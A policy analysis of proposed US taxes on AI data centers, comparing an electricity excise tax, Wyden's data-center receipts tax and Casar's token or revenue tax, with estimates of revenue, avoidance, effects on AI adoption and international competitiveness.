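A tax set as a percentage of the electricity bill could also penalize data centers that cover their own grid costs. Suppose a data center agrees to pay an extra $20 million a year in electricity charges so that its neighbors don't have to fund a new substation. With a 30% tax on its bill, that agreement would also raise its tax by $6 million a year.

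A charge per kilowatt-hour avoids both problems because it is based on the amount of electricity used, whatever the price. Its main weakness is that inflation erodes its value. At 3% inflation a year, a one-cent tax would be worth about three-quarters of a cent after ten years. The federal gasoline tax is also a fixed number of cents, and Congress has not raised it since 1993, so it would be wise to index the electricity tax to inflation from the start.

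### What the tax would raise

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. If its computers average 80% of that, they use 6.6 terawatt-hours a year, and a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost $66 million a year. At 50%, it would cost $41 million.

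"IT power" leaves out cooling and other overhead. Smith and colleagues estimate that buildings serving AI equipment used 14.5% more electricity in 2024 than the equipment alone. With this overhead included, the bill at 80% would be about $76 million. The law should define the tax base as the whole building's electricity, which is what a utility meter records.

Smith and colleagues estimate that U.S. data centers used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. They project growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring the total to about 302 terawatt-hours in 2026. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours. The table shows what different rates would raise if companies didn't change their behavior. The rows with a threshold are illustrations, since the national estimate isn't broken down by site size.

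| What the tax covers | Terawatt-hours | 1 cent | 3 cents | 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2026 | 302 | $3.0 billion | $9.1 billion | $15.1 billion |
| Only sites above a threshold, if they use half the total | 151 | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Only sites above 100 megawatts, if they use a quarter | 76 | $0.8 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.8 billion |
| The same sites, with the first 100 megawatts exempt | 50 | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
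| All data centers, 2030 | 649 | $6.5 billion | $19.5 billion | $32.5 billion |

The fourth row is based on an assumed average of 300 megawatts for sites above 100 megawatts, so exempting each site's first 100 megawatts removes a third of the tax these sites owe.

Salinas's office expects her one-cent tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Techstrong IT. That implies taxing only 176 terawatt-hours of electricity, less than the Berkeley estimate of what data centers used in 2024, so the revenue estimate is probably too low.

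Nobody knows exactly how much electricity the country's data centers use. Smith and colleagues estimate it from shipments of servers and chips and assumptions about how heavily they are used, which gives about 234 terawatt-hours for 2025. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, counted 256, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. The Energy Institute's figure was nearly 313, as McCarthy (2026) reported for Canary Media. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $800 million more a year on the highest estimate than on the lowest. The Berkeley figures exclude cryptocurrency mining, which Salinas's definition appears to cover.

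The 2030 forecast is even less certain. Smith and colleagues give a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, which would yield $5.2 billion to $8.4 billion at one cent per kilowatt-hour. Their central case is probably a little high because it assumes that every custom AI chip in the worldwide forecast goes to the United States. The International Energy Agency's 2025 forecast for 2030 was lower, at about 430 terawatt-hours.

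The Treasury would gain less on net because companies would deduct the tax as a business expense. If every payer were profitable, the lost corporate tax would reduce the $3.0 billion in 2026 to about $2.4 billion. The higher rates would also lead companies to use less power, so the 5-cent column is the least reliable.

A one-cent tax would be a small cost for the industry as a whole, about half of 1% of the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expects a few hyperscalers to invest in 2026. A legislator who wants substantial revenue would need a rate of several cents, and at that level the definitions and avoidance rules matter much more.

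### Making bigger data centers pay more

Warren may want a higher rate for bigger sites, not just a bigger bill. New York lawmakers have proposed such a tax for cryptocurrency miners. It would apply to facilities that use at least 2.25 million kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady 257 kilowatts, and the rate would rise with use from 2 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Push Crypto Mining Tax to Lower Energy Costs* put the expected revenue at $95 million in 2027 and $380 million a year through 2030. An industry group called the tax a "de facto ban".

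New York's threshold has the advantage of using annual consumption, which a meter records. Capacity is easier to dispute because it can mean the computing load a building's equipment can serve or the grid connection its owner requested. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they request.

Suppose a data center owes nothing if it draws less than a steady 100 megawatts, but owes tax on all its electricity once it reaches that level. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, going from 99 to 100 megawatts would trigger an annual bill of about $8.8 million, so many companies would stay at 99. Taxing only the electricity above the threshold would remove this jump, but it would also lower the tax on the largest sites.

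A national tax with rising rates might work like this:

- no tax on the first 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, which is a steady 10 megawatts
- 1 cent on each kilowatt-hour from there up to 876 million, or 100 megawatts
- 3 cents on everything above that

The tax on Colossus 2's computers would be about $180 million a year, an average of 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a site that draws a steady 50 megawatts, it would be $3.5 million a year, or 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

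If the owner divided Colossus 2 into ten equal data centers, each with its own meter, none would reach the 3-cent rate. Together they would owe $57.5 million, saving the owner $123 million a year with no cut in computing. The owner might not even have to move anything, if the law let it treat each building on a campus as a separate facility. Salinas's bill has no rule for combining split sites. That gap would matter a great deal with rising rates, but it hardly matters with a flat rate and a one-megawatt threshold, because nobody would split a giant data center into hundreds of pieces to save one cent.

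The best fix is to add up the electricity used by all companies under common control and apply the rates to the total. The corporate minimum tax already combines companies in a similar way. Combining their electricity use would also bring the tax closer to Warren's other aim of charging the companies that can afford it, because a trillion-dollar company couldn't lower its rate by using many small buildings. But a large company could still rent space from independent landlords, who would hold the utility accounts. To apply the right rate, the law would have to require separate meters for large tenants and reporting of their use. That is practical for a company that rents a whole hall, but less practical for one that rents computing by the minute.

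Even then, a company's electricity use is a poor guide to whether it can afford the tax. xAI, which owns Colossus 2, is among the leading AI companies that Ramzanali lists as unprofitable, though its parent, SpaceX, is wealthy.

Higher rates for big sites could also waste electricity. Data centers built for AI tend to be efficient, using about 1.15 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, compared with a national average of 1.45 in 2024. If a rising rate pushed work from a large modern site to an average one, the same computing could take about a quarter more electricity.

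For these reasons, a flat rate with a modest exemption for each group of companies looks better than a steeply graduated rate. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, exempting 10 megawatts of continuous use would be worth $876,000 a year. That would free many hospitals and universities from the tax but barely reduce what Microsoft owes.

### Clean power and more efficient chips

Virginia taxes data centers at the same rate on solar power as on coal power. Haner, in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, also objects that a data center that supplies all its own electricity pays as much per kilowatt-hour as one that strains the grid. The White House had defended taxing clean power in the cryptocurrency proposal by arguing that when a miner uses hydroelectric power, less is left for everyone else, and other customers turn to dirtier sources.

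That is a good argument for an existing dam but a weak one for a solar farm that a company builds to run its own data center. Households in the mid-Atlantic need data centers to bring new supply, and a flat tax gives companies no reason to add it. Congress could charge a lower rate on electricity from new plants that the company paid for. This would lose some revenue, and Congress would have to decide whether the company would have built the plant anyway. If the aim is to cut pollution, a separate tax on emissions would be more direct.

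Warren wants the tax to "scale with AI's impact", but a tax on electricity would grow more slowly than AI computing because each generation of chips does more work per kilowatt-hour. Suppose the tax rate stays the same, the amount of AI computing grows by 50% a year, and the electricity needed for each calculation falls by 20% a year. After four years, companies would be doing about five times as much computing but paying only about twice as much tax.

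Revenue would still rise in that example, and Smith and colleagues expect the same in practice because demand has been growing faster than efficiency. But the tax would collect less and less for each unit of AI work. Congress could raise the rate as chips improve, though that would take back part of the saving that encourages companies to buy efficient ones.

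## Testing the City Journal objection that the tax would slow the use of AI

A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise the cost of AI computing by less than 1%, too little to slow the spread of AI noticeably. At five cents, the increase would be about 4%, and the objection starts to matter, mainly for small customers and for work that companies could easily do abroad.

City Journal is the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Its reply to Warren argues that government should encourage AI's diffusion, meaning its spread from the companies that make it to ordinary firms and people, and "not tax the infrastructure needed to make it useful". The steps below are a reconstruction of the strongest argument for that thesis, so City Journal may not hold every one of them:

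1. The tax makes computing more expensive.
2. Data-center owners pass the cost on to the people and firms that use AI.
3. Smaller firms, which have the least to spend, use less AI or start later.
4. The country waits longer for productivity gains that are worth more than the tax raises.

The fourth step has some support from economics. Lautz and colleagues cite a large body of research finding that most of the benefit of a new technology goes to people other than its inventors. If a small manufacturer uses AI to cut costs, its customers may gain through lower prices. The manufacturer has no reason to count their gain when deciding how much AI to buy, so it may already buy too little, and a tax would make it buy less.

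### What the tax adds to the cost of computing

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI models a data center with a gigawatt of computing equipment, slightly more than Colossus 2 has. Owning and running it, including the chips and the building, costs about $8.5 billion a year. On Epoch's assumptions, it uses about 7.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs $591 million at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 7% of the total.

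The effect on prices depends on how much AI companies charge above their costs. *Inference economics of language models*, a 2025 paper, found that two open models sold for less than twice the cost of renting the chips to run them. If a company adds only the tax to its price, the price rises by the full percentage for a service sold at cost and by half as much for one sold at twice its cost. The last two rows below use the larger increase.

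| | 1 cent | 5 cents | 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax on the 1-gigawatt data center | $71 million | $355 million | $709 million |
| Price rise if the service sells at cost | 0.8% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Price rise if it sells at twice its cost | 0.4% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Added to a $20 monthly subscription | $0.17 | $0.83 | $1.67 |
| Added to a small firm's $7,200 yearly AI bill | $60 | $300 | $600 |

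The least certain assumption is how long the chips last. Epoch puts the yearly cost at about $13 billion if owners replace their equipment every three years and $7 billion if they keep it for seven years. A five-cent tax would add 2.7% to the yearly cost in the first case and 5.1% in the second.

The result is similar for newer chips. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a one-gigawatt data center using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to spend $1.3 billion a year on power and lose six times as much to hardware depreciation, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Those two costs alone total $9.1 billion a year. If the site drew a steady gigawatt all year, a tax of five cents per kilowatt-hour would add 4.8% to that total.

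The tax could raise the cost of ordinary cloud services by a larger percentage than the cost of AI. The average data center uses more electricity than an AI site to deliver each kilowatt-hour to its computers, and ordinary servers generally cost less per watt of power they draw. A small firm might therefore notice the tax more on its web hosting than on its chatbot.

### Who pays when computing is scarce and when it is plentiful

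Economists estimate how much of a tax buyers will bear with a simple formula:

buyers' share = S / (S + D)

S is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and D is the percentage by which buyers cut back. When computing is scarce, S is close to zero, because sellers can't quickly get more chips or grid connections, whatever the price. They already charge as much as customers will pay, so the price stays the same and the tax comes out of their profits.

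The market in 2026 has looked a lot like that. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), quotes a Wall Street analyst who said that anyone with power for their chips would find customers, "whatever the power costs". Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* reports that Amazon said its Trainium2 chips were largely sold out and the next version was nearly fully subscribed.

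Rental prices also suggest a shortage. In May 2026, the lowest on-demand price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues found for one of Nvidia's GB200 chips was $10.50 an hour. Owning and running the chip costs roughly $3 per hour of use, based on Epoch's figures and assuming it draws about two kilowatts. A five-cent tax would add about 12 cents to that cost. An owner with such a large margin wouldn't turn customers away over 12 cents, and an owner who could charge $10.62 would probably be doing so already.

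On-demand prices exaggerate the margin, because large customers get discounts for signing long contracts. Some of those contracts may let the owner pass on new taxes, in which case the customer would pay even during a shortage. But on the whole, Warren's assumption that very large companies would bear the tax is reasonable while computing is scarce.

The case against this objection gets weaker once supply catches up with demand. Investors will build new data centers only if they expect prices to cover all their costs, including the tax. If a 1% price rise brought 4% more supply and cut demand by 1%, buyers would bear 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of the tax.

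If companies overbuilt, the tax could raise the price of computing by far more than 4%, although the price would be much lower than it is now. Companies might compete until prices barely covered the cost of running chips they had already paid for. Electricity would be a large part of that cost, and the five-cent tax would raise Epoch's power price by 60%. The tax would also lead owners to retire old chips sooner, which would remove some of the cheapest computing from the market.

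A permanent tax would probably outlast the shortage, so a legislator should assume that users will eventually pay most of it.

### Whether smaller firms would use less AI

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes demand from independent developers and small teams as highly sensitive to price, and demand from companies that have built AI into their software as much less sensitive, since they can't easily remove it. This is plausible, but the paper classifies these groups without measuring how their demand responds to price.

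Usage records support the same conclusion. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through the OpenRouter platform, found that people pay a premium for help with finance and health, while low-cost models do best in high-volume uses such as role-play and programming. The median cost was 73 cents per million tokens, so a five-cent tax would add about 3 cents if providers passed it on in full. The study does not estimate how use would change if prices did.

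Suppose a small firm reacts strongly to price, cutting its AI use by 2% for every 1% increase, while a large company cuts its use by only 0.5%. A one-cent tax would reduce the small firm's use by less than 2%. A five-cent tax would reduce it by about 8%, and the large company's use by about 2%. City Journal is therefore right about the direction of the effect on diffusion, since a high enough tax would widen the gap between large and small users.

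But a firm could use less AI without giving it up. The $7,200 bill in the table would cover a year of $30 monthly subscriptions for 20 employees. At five cents, the firm would pay at most $300 more a year, which is less than it would cost most employers to train those 20 employees for an hour. A firm that minded the increase could also switch to a cheaper model.

### How much later the gains would arrive

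AI prices have been falling quickly, so one way to measure the harm is by how long falling prices would take to cancel the tax. *AI Token Futures Market* shows that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell rapidly between 2023 and 2025, though it warns that growing demand could reverse the trend. If prices halve every year, they would cancel a 4.2% increase in about three weeks and the increase from a one-cent tax in about four days. If prices fall by only 10% a year, this would take about five months and one month, respectively.

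A short delay could still do a lot of harm if the gains from AI are very large. A low tax rate doesn't fully answer that point because it also raises little money, so it is fairer to compare the harm per dollar raised. Suppose users bear the whole tax and cut their use by 1% for each 1% rise in price. Each dollar of revenue then comes with about a dollar less pre-tax spending on computing. If that dollar of computing would have brought other people 50 cents of benefit, they lose 50 cents for every dollar the tax raises, whether the rate is one cent or five.

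The 50 cents is invented, and the true figure could be much higher or even negative. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list harms that AI can impose on people who don't use it, including higher utility bills and lost work. They cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that when a company replaces workers with AI, it ignores the customers that other businesses lose because those workers have less to spend. If such harms are larger than the benefits to others, a tax that reduces AI use does something useful. City Journal's argument depends on the benefits being larger, and Warren doesn't try to show that they aren't.

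Faivre and Cen also think a tax on energy would push AI companies to develop more efficient ways of training and running models. That could offset some of the cost to users, but the incentive would be modest because electricity is a small part of a data center's yearly cost. A 10% saving on power would reduce that cost by only 0.7%.

Gordon and Patel, two critics closer to the political center, also warn that a specific tax on AI might slow its use without raising enough to deal with the national debt, according to Leddy, and they would rather change how the country taxes capital in general. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, they complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what they want it to do. An electricity tax involves a tradeoff between raising revenue and avoiding slower adoption. A one-cent tax would barely slow adoption, but it would raise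 only about $3 billion in 2026.

Bloomberg's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), an editorial published four weeks before Warren's article, objects to taxes meant to slow the replacement of workers. It accepts that many jobs will disappear but calls such taxes an attempt "to hold back the tide". This argument is stronger against Representative Casar's token tax, which he intends to slow job losses, than against Warren's electricity tax, which is mainly a way to raise money. A company that saves $50,000 by replacing an employee with software would still do so if the software cost 1% more.

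### Competition with China

Senator Mike Rounds objects to taxing AI mainly because of China. He told Roll Call that he would rather have decisions about the technology "made here at the forefront" than in China. The United States has a large lead to protect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 it had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, while China had 14%.

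An American electricity tax would do little to close that gap, because China is short of chips rather than electricity, and the tax wouldn't give it more chips. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, has more than enough to run every chip it can plausibly make. They estimate that its production of AI chips in 2026 will be only 1–2% of the American level, and US export controls limit the chips it can buy.

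China already has a cost advantage much larger than the one this tax would create. A 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion to build there and $4 billion in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. These figures leave out hardware, where the United States has its biggest advantage. The $1.6 billion difference would cover a one-cent tax on a site that size for more than 50 years, or a five-cent tax for about 11.

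Rounds would have a stronger case if the tax reduced what American companies could spend on research. A one-cent tax would have a tiny effect. A five-cent tax could take a few percent of what the largest companies are investing, which might matter if the race is close, though export controls and the speed of construction would still matter more.

### Whether data centers would move abroad

Lautz and colleagues were responding to the Warner and Wyden plans when they warned that investment could move overseas, but their warning applies to Warren's tax too. A data center in Canada could serve customers in Ohio without owing the tax. Faivre and Cen also expect companies to look for places with lower taxes, and say some could move their computing offshore. Lautz and colleagues don't estimate how much investment would move.

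Leddy quotes a similar warning from Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, that the business "picks up overseas instead". But Lincicome's warning, in *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is* (2026), is about governments blocking data centers, not taxing them. He also wants states to stop subsidizing data centers, and predicts that companies would still build them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make it possible to compare those subsidies with the tax. They modeled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center over its life, about $10 billion in the United States, and how much various changes would reduce it:

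| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| A one-year delay in opening | $550 million |
| A doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| The end of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A three-month delay | $178 million |

If electricity starts at Epoch's price of 8.34 cents, each extra cent costs about $53 million. A one-cent tax would reduce the data center's value by about 0.5%, and a five-cent tax by $264 million, or 2.6%. Ending the state incentives, as Lincicome recommends, would cost the owner more than a five-cent tax. If he is right that companies would keep building without the incentives, they would probably keep building with the tax. The Senate Finance Committee white paper also calls the federal incentives unnecessary for the current boom.

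Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that their model is more reliable for identifying which factors matter most than for estimating exact values. Much of the relevant data is private, and they assume that a chip earns the same revenue in every country. Their main finding is that companies care most about how soon a site can open, and the United States does well on that. They estimate that a typical project takes about 24 months in the United States, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany.

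The American position isn't secure, though. In the model, the Emirates rank first, about 3.5% ahead of the United States before counting the effects of the war with Iran. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well, so those three must be within about 5.5% of the United States. A five-cent tax could put it behind one or more of them. A company that left would be more likely to go to a US partner than to China, but American towns would still lose the construction work and property taxes.

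Training an AI model could move abroad more easily than some other work, because a company can do it far from its customers, while a hospital may need to keep patient records in the country. Owners wouldn't close existing sites over a few cents, because they have already paid for the buildings and grid connections. But chips account for most of the cost, and the cost calculation assumes that owners replace them every four years, so they could install the new ones abroad instead.

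Other countries already offer data-center operators a larger tax incentive to leave the United States than a five-cent American tax would create. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators that serve global customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than $500 million, about twice what the five-cent tax would cost.

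A tax on AI sold to American customers would be harder to escape by moving. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for token taxes, proposes collecting the tax where people use the tokens rather than where the model runs.

### The rate at which the objection becomes serious

City Journal's objection is weak for a tax of one or two cents but serious at around five. At five cents, AI services could cost about 4% more once the shortage ends, the most price-sensitive firms might use 8% less AI, and the United States could fall behind one or more rivals as a place to build data centers. At ten cents, the tax would cost a data center almost as much as opening a year late, which is enough in the Carnegie model to put the United States fifth.

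Five cents is a rough limit based on judgment, and it covers state and federal taxes together. A data center in Virginia already pays 1.1 cents, so a federal tax of about four cents would bring it to the limit. The limit would be lower if chips became much cheaper, because electricity would then be a larger share of the cost. It would also be lower after a crash in AI prices, because owners would have little profit left to absorb the tax.

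How Congress introduces the tax could matter as much as the rate. If confusion over which buildings count delayed a project by three months, the delay would cost its owner more than three times as much as a one-cent tax. Faster approval could offset the tax. Opening a month earlier would roughly make up for a one-cent tax, and opening four or five months earlier would make up for a five-cent tax. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast-track reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy, investing in the grid or making tax commitments. Legislators who want both the revenue and the data centers could pair the tax with quicker federal permits, although state regulators and utilities control many of the delays.

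## Choosing between electricity, revenue and AI output as the thing taxed

The day after Senator Ron Wyden proposed a new tax on data centers in August 2026, Gordon and Patel asked what lawmakers are trying to accomplish by taxing AI and what a tax can do about it. Warren mostly wants money for public programs, and she wants that money to grow as AI does. A tax on revenue fits that aim better than a tax on electricity, although electricity is easier to measure. At the rates in current bills, no AI tax would stop many companies from replacing workers.

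### What the tax is for

AI is probably too narrow a tax base if the aim is to raise as much money as possible. Gordon and Patel cite research by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner on how AI could change the federal debt, which is on course to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. Across the research's scenarios, AI lowers the 2056 figure by only 39 to 49 percentage points, so debt still reaches at least 126%. Taxing the resulting capital income at ordinary rates would leave debt below its current share of GDP. That is an argument for the parts of Warren's plan that raise taxes on capital in general, and against expecting much from a special tax on AI.

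The same research found that debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to people at the top. Ramzanali warns of nearly the opposite, because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor and the government taxes capital more lightly. Both could be right, because revenue falls if income merely moves from workers to owners but can rise if the economy grows enough at the same time.

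A tax meant to pay for harm should rise with the harm. A data center's electricity use roughly indicates the strain it puts on the grid, but it is a very poor measure of AI's effect on jobs.

To slow automation, a tax has to make AI more expensive for employers who are choosing between it and a worker. A tax on AI sales or tokens does that more directly than one on electricity. But a tax that stopped all automation would collect nothing from it, so Congress can't count on the same tax both to prevent layoffs and to pay for a large program.

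If the aim is to share AI's windfalls, the natural things to tax are profits and stock. Warren's argument that the public helped build AI supports that aim, which is one reason her wealth tax fits her reasoning better than her excise tax does.

### Wyden's tax on data-center receipts

The main alternative in the Senate is the Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, the white paper Wyden released on August 6. It would put a gross receipts tax, a tax on revenue with no deduction for costs, on companies that operate data centers in the United States. The rate would be in the "low single" digits, and the other examples here assume 2%.

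A gross receipts tax reaches companies that have no profits, but it can be harsh on those with thin margins. Suppose two operators each take in $1 billion and owe $20 million in tax. If one makes a profit of $300 million and the other makes $20 million, the tax takes about 7% of the first operator's profit and all of the second's.

Wyden's 2% tax would take about as much from a typical large site as a fairly high electricity tax. Epoch AI's model data center, with a gigawatt of computing equipment, costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. If it sold its services at cost, it would owe $170 million a year, or 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it charged twice its cost, it would owe $340 million, or 4.8 cents. Wyden's tax would therefore take more when computing is scarce and expensive and less after a crash in prices, while an electricity tax would charge the same amount per kilowatt-hour in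 both cases.

Wyden would exempt small corporate IT departments unless the business sells AI or cloud services. He would also exempt small local operators unless they sell to a hyperscaler. Public Citizen's *Response to Senator Ron Wyden’s Data Center Tax Proposal* (2026) notes that the white paper never defines "small". The consumer group suggests a threshold of 20 megawatts and wants small operators to register with the Internal Revenue Service so that hyperscalers can't use the exemption to avoid the tax.

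**Relief for older assets.** For all but the largest companies, the tax would drop by the percentage of a data center's assets that predate 2024. In the white paper's example, a site has $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025. The older assets are 20% of the total, so a $100,000 tax bill drops to $80,000.

Public Citizen worries that companies could expand old sites to keep the relief. The formula already prevents most of that. If the owner in the example added $5 million of new servers, the older share, and with it the discount, would drop to 10%. A smaller loophole remains because the calculation uses the assets' original cost, so an owner could keep nearly worthless servers from 2023 and still count them at full price.

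**Companies that serve themselves.** Google can run its own AI in its own data center without sending anyone a bill. A tax on actual receipts would miss that computing, and it would reward a company for charging an affiliate too little. Wyden's answer is a deemed minimum, a figure for receipts that the government builds up from costs. The white paper doesn't settle the percentages, but it could work like this for a site with $10 billion of buildings and equipment:

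1. Count part of the cost of the assets each year. At one-fifth, that is $2 billion.
2. Add the year's running expenses, such as rent, wages and electricity. If these are $500 million, the total is $2.5 billion.
3. Add a profit markup based on returns in the technology industry. At 20%, the deemed minimum is $3 billion.
4. Compare this with actual receipts and tax whichever is larger.

At 2%, the company owes $60 million, even if it reports no receipts or bills its own AI division only $1 billion. If it sells $4 billion of computing to outsiders, it owes $80 million.

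The choice of percentages matters a good deal. With a 40% markup the minimum tax would be $70 million, and counting a quarter of the asset cost instead of a fifth would make it $72 million. Companies will lobby hard over both percentages, and Congress should set them in law rather than leave them to each administration.

The white paper suggests applying the minimum to any operator whose data-center assets cost more than $25 billion. The minimum would also cover a data center that provides more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. That second test would cover an AI company that rents its computing. It would also give a data center's owner a reason to keep a large customer's share of its services at or below half, though Wyden's staff would extend the rules to large companies that control a site through financing or guarantees.

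The white paper does not settle how to treat foreign data centers that serve US customers, which is a more serious gap. It does cover data centers in space, which would owe the tax on services sold to US customers.

Public Citizen would add an excise tax on energy to Wyden's tax and lower it for data center owners who cut local household electricity rates by at least 1%. This would link Warren's idea more closely to household electricity bills. But regulators set those rates and fuel prices affect them, so an owner could get the discount by luck or miss it despite paying for new power plants.

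The real estate industry objects to being singled out. *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026), from an industry group's Roundtable Weekly, says the plan would in effect keep investors from using real estate investment trusts to fund new data centers. These trusts own property and generally pay no corporate tax on income they pass on to shareholders. Wyden's plan would end that advantage for rent from new data centers. The objection is reasonable as a matter of neutral tax policy, but it doesn't show that data centers need the advantage.

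### What Wyden added in October

On October 23, Wyden released draft legal text for the tax and a separate bill for workers. The tax package now also denies research credits to data centers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Public Citizen had suggested in August that the committee look at those credits. The announcement still gives no tax rate or revenue estimate.

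Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, are co-sponsors of the worker bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. It has three main parts:

- Stronger unemployment insurance. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by 2028, and the federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits. When unemployment reaches 8.5%, benefits could last 52 weeks, as Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported.

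- A jobseeker's allowance for people whom the regular system misses, including gig workers. Depending on the final rules, this could also help new graduates.

- Transition wages, which would support workers displaced by AI while they study or retrain for better-paid jobs, along with a pilot program of scholarships.

The first two parts don't require anyone to prove why a job disappeared, so they avoid the problem that weakened Trade Adjustment Assistance. The transition wages could bring that problem back, because a laid-off bookkeeper might have to show that the job was lost to software and not because a client left.

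Wyden presents the data-center tax as a way to fund help for workers, but the tax and the benefits are in separate drafts, so Congress could pass one without the other. The benefits would expand in a recession, but the money raised by the tax would depend on data-center revenue. In a year when the tax didn't cover the benefits, the government would need to borrow or use money it had saved.

### Casar's tax on tokens or revenue

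Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax AI companies' output instead of their buildings. A company would owe the higher of two amounts. When unemployment is 5% or less, these are 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

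Casar argued in The American Prospect in May that a token tax is practical because AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. But in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the center-right think tank American Action Forum, questioned how anyone would identify a single token. Companies divide text in different ways, so one model may treat a long word as one token while another splits it into three.

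How much this matters depends on whether the tax is a fixed sum per token or a percentage of value. Suppose a company charges $2 per million tokens, then redesigns its system so that each token covers twice as much text. The same job now takes half as many tokens, and the company charges $4 per million. A fixed tax per token would raise half as much from that job as before, while a tax on value, like the one in Casar's bill, would raise the same amount.

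Casar gave a different reason for the two calculations. He told The New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, that charging the higher of the two amounts keeps companies from "gaming the system" by redefining tokens. The design is more useful for taxing computing that companies give away or use themselves. At the starting rates, the token calculation produces the larger bill only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which could happen at a company with many free users. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue that processed tokens worth $18 billion would owe $360 million instead of $300 million.

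The hard part is then valuing tokens that nobody bought. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a company that tracks legislation, says the bill uses fair market value. A company could argue that its free service is worth only what the cheapest rival charges, while the government might point to the company's own list price. If the government won, some companies would cut back their free services, which would slow AI's spread among ordinary people more than you would expect from the tax rate.

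Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to tax. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a business deploying one would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. An employer could easily say that it installed the model to improve service and that the layoffs had another cause. Companies would also have an incentive to replace a taxed subscription with an open-weight model on their own servers.

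Casar says the tax would help cancel the advantage companies get from automating a job, but the effect would be small. A company that spends $100,000 on a salary owes $7,650 in payroll tax. If it spends the $100,000 on AI instead and the seller passes on the full 3%, the tax adds $3,000, about two-fifths as much. In practice, an employer will usually switch only if the AI is much cheaper. If software costing $20,000 does the work, the tax is $600, and the employer still saves more than $87,000. The tax rate would have to exceed 400% to make the worker cheaper.

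The bill looks better as a source of money. Each $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion, about what a one-cent electricity tax would raise in 2026. Casar argued in the same interview that taxing AI revenue is better than raising the corporate tax because AI sales would grow as AI took jobs, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. Osmonbekov reported that Dario Amodei has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, and conceded that it was against his own economic interest.

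The bill sets its tax rates by U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the official unemployment count. A recession unrelated to AI would raise U-4 and therefore the tax. That would be unfair if the tax is meant to charge for AI's harm, but it would bring in money when the jobs program needed it most. Like the official rate, U-4 also doesn't count graduates who have settled for worse jobs.

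Casar and Wyden disagree about what displaced workers need. Casar told the Times that relying on training alone would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". If AI reduces the total amount of work, he is right that retraining can't be enough. So far, though, the evidence shows weak hiring in some occupations while the rest of the economy adds jobs, and retraining can still help in that situation.

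### The case against taxing computing power

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects to compute taxes, which he defines in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* as taxes on chips, processing time, data-center electricity or some similar stand-in for AI work. His objection therefore applies to Warren's excise tax, although he published the essay a week after her article and doesn't mention it.

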